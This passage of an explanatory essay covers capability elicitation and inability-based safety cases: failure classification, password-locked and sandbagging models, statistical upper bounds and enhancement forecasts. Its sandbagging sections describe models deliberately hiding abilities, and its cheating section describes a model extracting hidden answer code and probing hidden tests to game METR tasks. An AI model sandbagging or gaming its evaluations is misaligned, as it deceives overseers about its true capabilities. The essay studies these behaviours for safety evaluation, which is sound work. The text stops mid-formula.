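| M checked each step so carefully that it ran out of tokens | Trade-off | Telling M to hurry would help here but cause careless mistakes elsewhere | Testers either fix it, or let it stand after trying to fix it on the development set |

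Bad habits are harder to classify than bugs. METR counts a habit as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if the model mostly errs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use has a spurious failure, because one line in the prompt could correct for it. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the failure is real.

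### Which failures testers may fix

On the development set, testers find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run the tasks again. They can stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can also stop after dealing with the five most important.

If a spurious failure occurs on the test set, METR lets testers correct the mistake and continue the run from that point, fix the cause and start again, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures, because working to fix them would tune the model to the tasks meant to measure it.

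An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts. Each failed run needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer checks that the failure was real or a trade-off, and that the testers had a good reason for not fixing it: it never came up on the development set, it resisted their attempts to fix it, their fix didn't carry over, or it ranked below the top five. METR's wording requires "at least one" of these two conditions. Read literally, that would allow testers to leave a spurious failure unfixed if it was new on the test set. But METR tells testers to fix such failures, so both conditions probably have to hold.

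METR also lists warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may be crashing. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests testers have fitted the scaffold to the tasks they practised on. If the total drops significantly after testers discard or repeat runs, METR treats this as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

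M's testers read all 69 failed transcripts and find four spurious failures and five trade-offs. They fix all nine and rerun the tasks. M still fails every one, now because it misunderstands the target, so its score stays at 31%. The testers could have saved time by counting the nine as solved, because the resulting 40% would still have been well below the 60% threshold.

METR's guidelines would have let the testers leave the trade-offs unfixed after working on them in development. Those guidelines were meant for general autonomy, where a fix that helps on one task and hurts on another may be of little use. But an attacker who wants to break into one kind of server won't care if the fix makes M worse at everything else. Testers making a claim about the weights should therefore treat trade-offs as fixable.

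### How well the categories hold up

METR called its guidelines informed guesses partly because it had not confirmed by experiment that the three types are natural groups or respond to elicitation as it expected. Its evaluation of GPT-4o, later in 2024, is the closest thing to a test. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classified 78 (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and six (4%) as trade-offs.

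METR then tried to repair ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Researchers rewound each run to that moment, sampled several new actions and chose the first without the fault. They did the same whenever the fault came back. Four of the ten then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the cause was that the agent got stuck repeating itself.

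This is weak evidence that spurious failures can hide real ability. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 12% to 74%. Some of the four successful runs might also have succeeded on a second try without correction. And METR repaired only one type of mistake, chosen because it was easy to repair. The experiment didn't test whether the failures METR had labelled real would persist after further work, which matters more for an upper bound.

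Probably not all of them would. METR counts a failure as real even when the scaffold causes it, if a better scaffold would take a lot of work to build. M's attacker has about 260 engineer-weeks for that work. A "real" failure is therefore one that testers know of no quick way to fix, and a determined attacker may still fix it with more time.

The categories are also hard to separate. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a trade-off. In OpenAI's cyber tests, gpt-oss abandoned promising approaches too early, and two careful reviewers could classify that differently.

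Sometimes an evaluator can't put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had already tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A developer that reported only the comparison would have left out the caveat that matters for an inability argument.

### The UK protocol

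METR's procedure is mostly about individual failed runs. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is more about whether a new prompt, tool or scaffold has really improved the model. Under this protocol, researchers establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study.

For M, the baseline could be the fine-tuned model in its simple scaffold, with the same tasks and token budget. If testers changed the scaffold and the budget together, they wouldn't know which had raised the score. A pilot on five or ten tasks would reveal a broken tool or a faulty scoring program before the full run.

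AISI also tells researchers to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the training data, prompts or scaffold. If M's fine-tuning data included a solution to one of the held-out tasks, M could solve that task from memory. The inflated score is a problem even when the aim is an upper bound, because it can make a weak method look like the best available, and testers might then stop looking for a better one.

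The opposite problem is a mismatch between training and test tasks. M could learn a lot from puzzles about websites and still fail the held-out tasks because those involve mobile phones. Its low score would then be partly due to the choice of training puzzles.

AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These reports are also useful in a safety case. For example, a report that the last three of six scaffolds added nothing is more informative about a model's limits than the best score alone. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, and its published summary has no stopping rule like METR's.

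### Known-answer tests

Testers can follow both procedures carefully and still miss an ability. To find out how often this happens, they need a model whose true ability they know. In a known-answer test, researchers hide an ability in a model, and testers try to recover it. METR's guidelines suggest such a test as an optional check on the whole evaluation.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, then try to bring it out by fine-tuning without the password.

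One way to express the result is as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (score with the password − score while hidden)

Suppose M's testers lock a copy of M in this way. The copy solves 4 of the 50 development tasks without the password and 12 with it, a difference of 8. After elicitation, it solves 11 without the password, a gain of 7. The recovery rate is 7/8, or 88%, so the testers' methods miss about an eighth of the hidden capability, at least when it is hidden this way.

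Greenblatt and colleagues tried programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining faults in code, and a small artificial task. How much they recovered depended mainly on what they had to train with:

| Training material | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|
| High-quality example answers | Most of the hidden ability, often from a single example on tasks with long answers; multiple-choice questions took a few hundred |
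| Example answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own ability, but often far less than the hidden ability |
| No good examples, only a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of the ability in programming and explaining faults; less in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a right answer to reinforce |

The result for weaker examples applies to real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. This could have left some of Claude 3's ability hidden.

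The successes may also make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had given their models a simple rule to follow, and an ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to elicit. In the artificial task, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a harder version of the test. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability, and a second team had to identify them. The second team judged one of the five models correctly when it could only prompt them and examine their outputs and internal activity, and two when it could also train them.

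Recovering the ability was easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the test restored both models' full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed it only after the game. The same training raised an honest model's score on a set of science questions by ten points, which made that model look suspicious.

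The password restored 13 points to the score of the model that concealed its hacking skills, but fine-tuning on a single example added about 35, a recovery rate of roughly 270%. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something other than the hidden ability. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so the example game showed them the winning moves.

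These false alarms are a problem for someone trying to catch a dishonest model. They matter less for a claim about the weights, because an attacker gains the extra points whether or not the model was hiding them. Testers still have to exclude cases like the noughts and crosses, where the training example gives away the answer.

Fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on models made from the open model Mistral, using both its base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Some were locked with a password, and others had circuit breaking, the defence that scrambles a model's internal processing. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy.

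| Method | Password, base | Password, instruction-trained | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of parameters | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

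Two simple prompting methods did much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Prompting with five worked examples recovered less than half as much as fine-tuning did on the base model with circuit breaking. A tester who relied on any single prompting or fine-tuning method would have badly underestimated at least one model. The paper's own method came within about six points of the best result on all four models. Repeating a method also matters, because results can vary between trials. The 28% for fine-tuning the whole model is an average of five trials, with a spread of about 17 points either way.

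Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that recovery depends on both how well the researchers locked the model and how strong the elicitation is. That may explain why fine-tuning did worse here than in 2024, though the models and training data also differed. Either way, a high recovery rate on one locked model does not show that the same method will work on another. Testers should try several ways of hiding an ability and report the worst recovery rate along with the average.

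### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide an ability without anyone having trained it to. In the Redwood Research post, Clymer sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on fine-tuning to remove sandbagging:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance, so the model gets a lower reward or a worse error score when it holds back.
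3. Training removes the behaviour it penalises.

The premise about the training tasks has the same weakness as helpful-only training, because the model may hold back on only a few important tasks. Clymer imagines a developer who splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model holds back on just one task and it is in the test set, the training does not address the problem.

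Taylor and colleagues saw this in their experiments. One of their two models underperformed on many tests, and training it on one usually improved its results on the others. The other model underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tests barely changed its hacking score. They also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, much as a developer does to make a helpful-only model. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the hidden abilities didn't come back, and most scores got worse.

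Whether training penalises underperformance depends on the quality of the example answers or the grading. If the model could do better than the people who write the examples, it can match them and still perform below its ability. If graders can't tell a good attempt from a mediocre one, training doesn't penalise the mediocre one. This is less of a problem in cybersecurity, where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

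Even a correct penalty may not stop a model from underperforming. Rare underperformance has little effect on the model's average error, so training may not remove it. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the model might avoid promising approaches. Clymer suggests that people propose approaches and check that the model follows them.

Fine-tuning on M's 350 training tasks is a reasonable defence against a general habit of failing at hacking, but it wouldn't help with a kind of task that appears only in the held-out set. Before relying on the fine-tuned score, the testers should check that every kind of task in the held-out set also appears in training, and that the scoring program reliably distinguishes success from failure.

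Known-answer tests can support these premises but not prove them. Researchers deliberately built every model in such tests to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently. Researchers also can't build a model to hide an ability that nobody has yet observed. Clymer thinks that success on a few varied examples would do much to answer the worry about artificial models, because theory gives good reason to expect training to remove a simple habit of holding back. This is a fair argument for current methods, but the poor fine-tuning results on the Mistral models suggest that testers shouldn't rely on the theory alone.

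### When the model cheats

Successes need checking as well. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

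METR calculated Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

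The way testers score cheating can greatly change the result. As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. Its success rate is 8/20, or 40%, if testers count cheating as failure, 8/14, or 57%, if they leave those attempts out, and 14/20, or 70%, if they count them as successes. The model's 50% time horizon is probably under ten hours by the first rule and over ten by the other two. Leaving attempts out also removes data on the longest tasks when the cheating is concentrated there. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of them.

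METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but the test provided little of the evidence for it.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for comparing how well models do the intended work, but it is a poor rule for an upper bound, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. METR's 2024 guidelines already limited how readily testers could dismiss successes, allowing them to change and repeat a task after a suspicious success only if the task has a clear bug or people now find it much easier than before.

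A bug that exposes the hidden answers would qualify, so testers could fix it and rerun the task. If they can't, a cautious developer should count the attempt as a success. M's developer would find such a success especially hard to dismiss, because breaking into the program that grades a cyber test is itself a cyberattack.

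## From a test score to an upper bound

M's testers now have a defensible score of 31%. The developer claims that nobody working within the budget can reach 60%, so it needs an argument that gets from that score to an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations show what a model can do but "cannot establish upper bounds on AI system capabilities".

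### The case against upper bounds

Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's capabilities. More training, another scaffold or a new way of using the model might succeed where every earlier method failed. In one test they cite, models try to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a later scaffold, from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

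They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of an attack might learn the missing skills while carrying it out, so low scores on the parts don't show whether it could complete the whole attack.

The objection is logically right, because no number of failed methods proves that the next one will fail. The 66-point Naptime gain is also a fair warning, since it is more than twice the gap between M's score and its threshold. But the gain was that large mostly because the first test was weak. METR found little difference between scaffolds that already had the basics, and M's testers have tried six scaffolds and three kinds of training.

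Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a capability is missing. That doesn't follow. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if it existed. Suppose that before testing, the developer sees a 20% chance that M's attacker could reach 60%. If the testers would discover this nine times out of ten, then their failure to do so lowers the chance to

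0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If they would discover it only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. Neither result is proof, but the first is much better evidence. Known-answer tests come closest to measuring this discovery rate, although Taylor and colleagues say their own audit was too small to give any quantitative guarantee.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception that covers claims like M's. For misuse, testers need to consider only what people could elicit, which may be less than the model's full potential. Evaluations could then work in principle if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation state. They add that once the weights are public or stolen, attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as the testers. M's testers would then have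 no advantage from special access, and would need at least as much skill, time and money as the ten engineers in the claim.

The objection is stronger for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester brought out. The objection is also explicitly about behavioural tests. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, argues that some hidden abilities will not show up in any behavioural test of an unchanged model. Fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights creates a slightly different model, which may no longer hide them. The paper reports that noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. A rise like this can reveal that a model was holding back, but a model whose score doesn't rise may still be doing so.

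### Proof and a bound good enough to act on

Safety engineers in other industries accept safety cases that fall short of proof. An established definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires a safety case only to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Clymer and colleagues express this standard as a probability that the deployed system causes a catastrophe, which must be below an agreed level (their example is 0.1%).

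An argument with several premises is less certain than any one of them. If it has four, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four hold is 0.95^4, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance that the argument fails. The chance of an attack is lower, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is faulty. To be 99.9% sure of all four premises, the developer would have to be about 99.975% sure of each, and nobody can judge the skill of a red team that precisely.

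Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in their safety-case template as true or false, but suggest that probabilities would be more accurate. Balesni and colleagues expect that current methods would very likely produce badly calibrated probabilities. Both can be right, because rough probabilities are a poor basis for a final figure but still help a developer find the premise that most needs work.

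### Four premises and how they fail

An inability argument based on test scores can be reduced to four premises:

1. Anyone using the model to cause the harm would need it to be able to do the proxy task.
2. The proxy task, as tested, is no harder than the matching part of the real attack.
3. The testers' elicitation was at least as strong as the actor's would be.
4. The model's score is below the threshold, even allowing for chance.

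The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks. Its example is a person with some technical background but no expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and the model has to stay below an apprentice's level on both. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might not follow from its evidence.

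The first premise fails if there is another route to the harm. A model that fails both sets of challenges might still write emails that trick an employee into giving away a password. The template deals with this by testing the easiest known routes, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list may omit them. Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed procedure for making such a list complete.

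To handle new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and on taking the model offline if necessary. Once other people have the weights, the developer can still watch for new kinds of attack, though it may not notice harm in time. It can no longer effectively take the model offline, and nothing else in the template makes up for this when the claim is about the weights.

The claim about M doesn't depend on the first premise because it covers only the 100 tasks. It could be true even if M is dangerous in a way those tasks don't measure. So the developer needs the premise if it uses the claim to argue that publishing M is safe.

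The second premise fails when a test is difficult for reasons unrelated to the dangerous skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives refusals, faulty infrastructure and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) as examples. An attacker could solve the CAPTCHA and let the model continue, while an automated test would record a failure. The paper recommends small tests in which people step in to clear such obstacles. It describes the result as an upper bound on what agents can achieve, but the best observed performance is still a lower bound on what an attacker could get.

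Tests can also be easier than real work. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a real task a model can handle. If he is right, this strengthens the case that a model lacks a capability when it fails a test, because failing an easier version of a task is better evidence of inability than failing the real one. It helps less if attackers can choose their targets, since they may look for systems as tidy as the test.

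The threshold has the same problem. In the template, the developer has to know how well an unaided non-expert and an apprentice would score, preferably from experiments with real people. Goemans and colleagues point out that study volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation. They also warn that commercial pressure may lead developers to choose tasks their model does badly on.

The third premise depends on all the work in the preceding sections. In the template, under-elicitation is either ordinary lack of effort or sandbagging, and supervised fine-tuning counts as evidence against both. Balesni and colleagues describe how that evidence can mislead. Suppose a model could solve hard physics problems by writing simulations, but all the training examples solve them with algebra. Fine-tuning would steer the model towards its weaker method and lower its score. They also note that on a task with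 many steps, the model's own actions soon lead to situations the training examples didn't cover.

The next claim in the template is that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this without evidence. Barnett and Thiergart deny something close to it, so a developer who adopts the template has stated Barnett and Thiergart's objection clearly but hasn't answered it. Buhl and colleagues, who published a similar sketch a month earlier, do not claim that a safety case built on it would be sufficient or sound.

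### What the sample size allows

The fourth premise is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose M fails one important task in all 50 attempts. Its chance of success on each attempt, p, could still be above zero. Fifty independent failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^50, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer, 6%. Even a 6% limit may be too high, because an attacker may make many attempts. The table shows which success rates are still possible after different numbers of failures.

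| Failures, with no success | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 58 times as many failures as the attacker has attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58). For an attacker who can try 1,000 times, that is about 58,000 failures. Few developers would pay for that many attempts at a long task.

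Testers can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. Balesni and colleagues mention splitting a task that the model never completes into smaller steps and estimating its chance of success on each. The chance of completing the whole task then depends on whether the attacker can save progress. A model that completes each of five steps half the time gets through all five in one run about 3% of the time (0.5^5). An attacker who can repeat each step until it works needs an average of ten tries across the five steps.

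For a score over many tasks, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model scores s on n tasks, the 95% interval contains every true success rate p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For M's 31 out of 100, it runs from 23% to 41%. The upper end is still 19 points below the threshold.

This calculation treats the 100 tasks as independent samples from a larger supply of similar tasks. If they came in 20 groups of five, and M always solved or failed a whole group, the test would contain only about 20 independent results and the upper limit would be about 53%.

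The claim about M, however, covers only these 100 tasks, so the only source of chance is variation between runs, which is usually smaller. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If M always solves 20 of its tasks, never solves 58, and solves the other 22 half the time, its expected score is 31%, and 95% of runs would fall within about 5 points of that. Running every task several times, as METR does with six runs each, would show whether M's results follow this pattern.

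### Why the interval leaves out the elicitation gap

The 41% limit applies to M with one fine-tuning run and one scaffold. It describes how that combination might score on more tasks of the same kind, and doesn't limit what a different combination would score.

As released, M solved 12 tasks, which gives an interval of 7% to 20%. The testers later got 31% from the same starting weights. The first interval was correct for M as released, but anyone who took 20% as a limit on the weights would have been wrong by at least 11 points. Testing on 10,000 tasks would shrink the interval around 31% to about one point either way, but it wouldn't reduce the elicitation gap.

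When testers try many set-ups and report the best score, they tend to overstate what that set-up can do. Suppose they try six scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and each scaffold has a true success rate of 30%. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 6.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the six will score about 38% on average. This overestimate makes an inability claim more cautious, but it can also make a useless change look like progress.

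The more serious error is choosing the wrong scaffold. If one scaffold has a true success rate of 36% and another 30%, the worse one will do at least as well on 50 tasks about a quarter of the time. Testers who then run it on the held-out tasks will get a fair score for the worse scaffold, which will understate the best an attacker could do. They can reduce this risk by running the two or three leading scaffolds on more tasks before choosing.

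M's testers chose their scaffold using 50 separate tasks, so that choice did not inflate the 31%. But they used the held-out tasks to compare fine-tuning methods and to compare the final two versions of M, taking the higher score each time. The 31% may therefore slightly overstate how well that set-up performs.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point well, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too long for the model.

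In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by The Decoder, METR put this model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

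The 55-hour figure can't serve as an upper bound. Because there are so few long tasks, it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. It also depends on how long people would need for each task, which METR often has to estimate from a few attempts. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in those times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though a reduction anywhere from zero to 60% was plausible.

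A model can saturate a test without being dangerous, because proxy tasks are often easier than the real attack. But the developer can then no longer use the test to argue that the model is incapable of the attack, and needs a harder proxy task or a different argument.

Harder tasks are slow to build and difficult to score. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The new suite therefore contains work that current models fail, but people have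 to judge the results.

The added tasks may not stay hard for long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models now have time horizons of about a working week, and that these horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks four times as long in a little over seven months.

### Arguing from other models, missing skills and trends

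When scores alone don't support a limit, developers can compare the model with one they have already judged to be below the threshold. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was below its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons. This was partly because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

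A test flaw that affects two models equally matters less to the difference between their scores than to either score alone. In its January notes on time horizons, METR (2026) says error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for each model's figure.

But the conclusion can be no more certain than the judgement about the reference model, and Anthropic held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Two models with equal scores can also have different elicitation gaps. In Starace's comparison, the choice of scaffold mattered far more for Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions. A developer who compares the two models' scores in one scaffold learns little about which could score higher with better elicitation.

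Small differences can also add up over a series of releases. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision to place its next model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, but objects that the company didn't specify a number that would have put it above. In the system card he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the work people did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could approve every release and still cross the threshold. Comparing every model with a fixed reference would show the total change.

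A developer can also argue that the model lacks a skill that the harm requires. Sometimes this is certain, as in Balesni and colleagues' example of GPT-2, whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. Usually the argument is another capability claim that needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case on the claim that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Its listed limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes or that they could change suddenly with scale.

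This route works better for risks from models acting alone than for misuse, because an attacker can supply a skill the model lacks. Balesni and colleagues note that someone could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could never have devised. M might be unable to plan an attack on a company's network, but any of the ten engineers in the claim about M could write the plan and use M to find the network's flaws.

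Trends across a family of models provide a third kind of evidence. If larger models generally do better on a dangerous task, an unexpected drop or plateau suggests that the newest model is sandbagging or that its test went wrong. Balesni and colleagues say this reasoning works only if the ability grows predictably, the forecast describes that growth correctly, and the models differ only in size and computing power. The last condition is hard to meet because developers often change data and training methods between models. Barnett and Thiergart add that a breakthrough, including a better elicitation method, could break the trend without warning.

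Suppose three smaller models in M's family scored 13%, 19% and 25% with the same elicitation. M's 31% then roughly fits the trend, which suggests that nothing went wrong with M's test in particular. But if the scaffold lacked a tool that all four models needed, their scores would all be too low and the trend would look just as smooth.

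## Setting a margin for methods not yet invented

The 41% limit on M's score applies to attackers who have only the methods M's testers had. But the claim about M runs until 31 December 2027, so it also covers training recipes and scaffolds that other people publish before then. These could let an attacker reach a higher score with the same weights.

Developers can allow for later improvements in elicitation by leaving a safety margin between the estimated upper bound and the threshold. For M, the margin is 19 percentage points, from 41% to 60%. Its developer has to argue that new methods will add less than that within the attacker's budget, without knowing what the methods will be.

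### Compute-equivalent gain

The obvious guide is how much past enhancements added, but researchers measured them on different tests. Ten points on a mathematics exam and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, of an enhancement is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

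1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 30%, and a search tool raises this to 37%. If a model of the same family, trained with five times as much compute, scores 37% without the tool, the tool has a CEG of 5.

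Often no model with exactly the right score exists, so researchers have to extrapolate. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds s points on some test, and an enhancement adds g points, then

CEG = 10^(g/s)

One of the study's examples is a verifier, a model that rates many solutions to a mathematics problem and picks the best. Training the verifier on every step of the reasoning, rather than only on the final answer, added 8 points. A larger model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 8.7 points, so the step-by-step training has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 8.

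### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds and estimated their gains from published results. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
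| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | A verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

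Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, summarizes the typical gain as equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. The summary's headline figure, 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the cost, describes only some of the enhancements. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though the cleaned scientific papers were an expensive exception. The low cost puts these methods within reach of many attackers. The study cites an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, half of what M's attacker can spend.

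Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative together. Many of the estimates are lower bounds that depend on comparing different models. For example, the model with the calculator and search engine beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they estimated a CEG of over 20 for its tools. That estimate is correct only if GPT-3 is a fair substitute for a larger version of the same model.

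The survey recommends a "safety buffer": requiring protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one currently considered dangerous. To set the buffer's size, a developer also needs to know how quickly enhancements accumulate on one model, which the survey did not measure.

### A forecast of yearly gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much future enhancements would improve a model. They worked with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, and focused on models whose weights are published or stolen. For such a model, the relevant trend is how well the old weights perform with ever newer enhancements. They counted enhancements that cost up to 10% of the original training cost and make the model up to 100 times more expensive to run.

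They began with published gains and reduced them to fit an "average task". For example, they cut the gain from a web-browsing tool from 20 to 8 because the tool mostly helped with answering questions. They then allowed for overlap between enhancements by raising each new gain to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 means the enhancement adds nothing to the earlier ones, and a power of 1 means it adds its full effect. For a set of tools with a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, they multiplied the running total by 7^0.3, or about 1.8.

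Finally, they put the totals for the five kinds of enhancement in order of size, from C₁ to C₅, and combined them:

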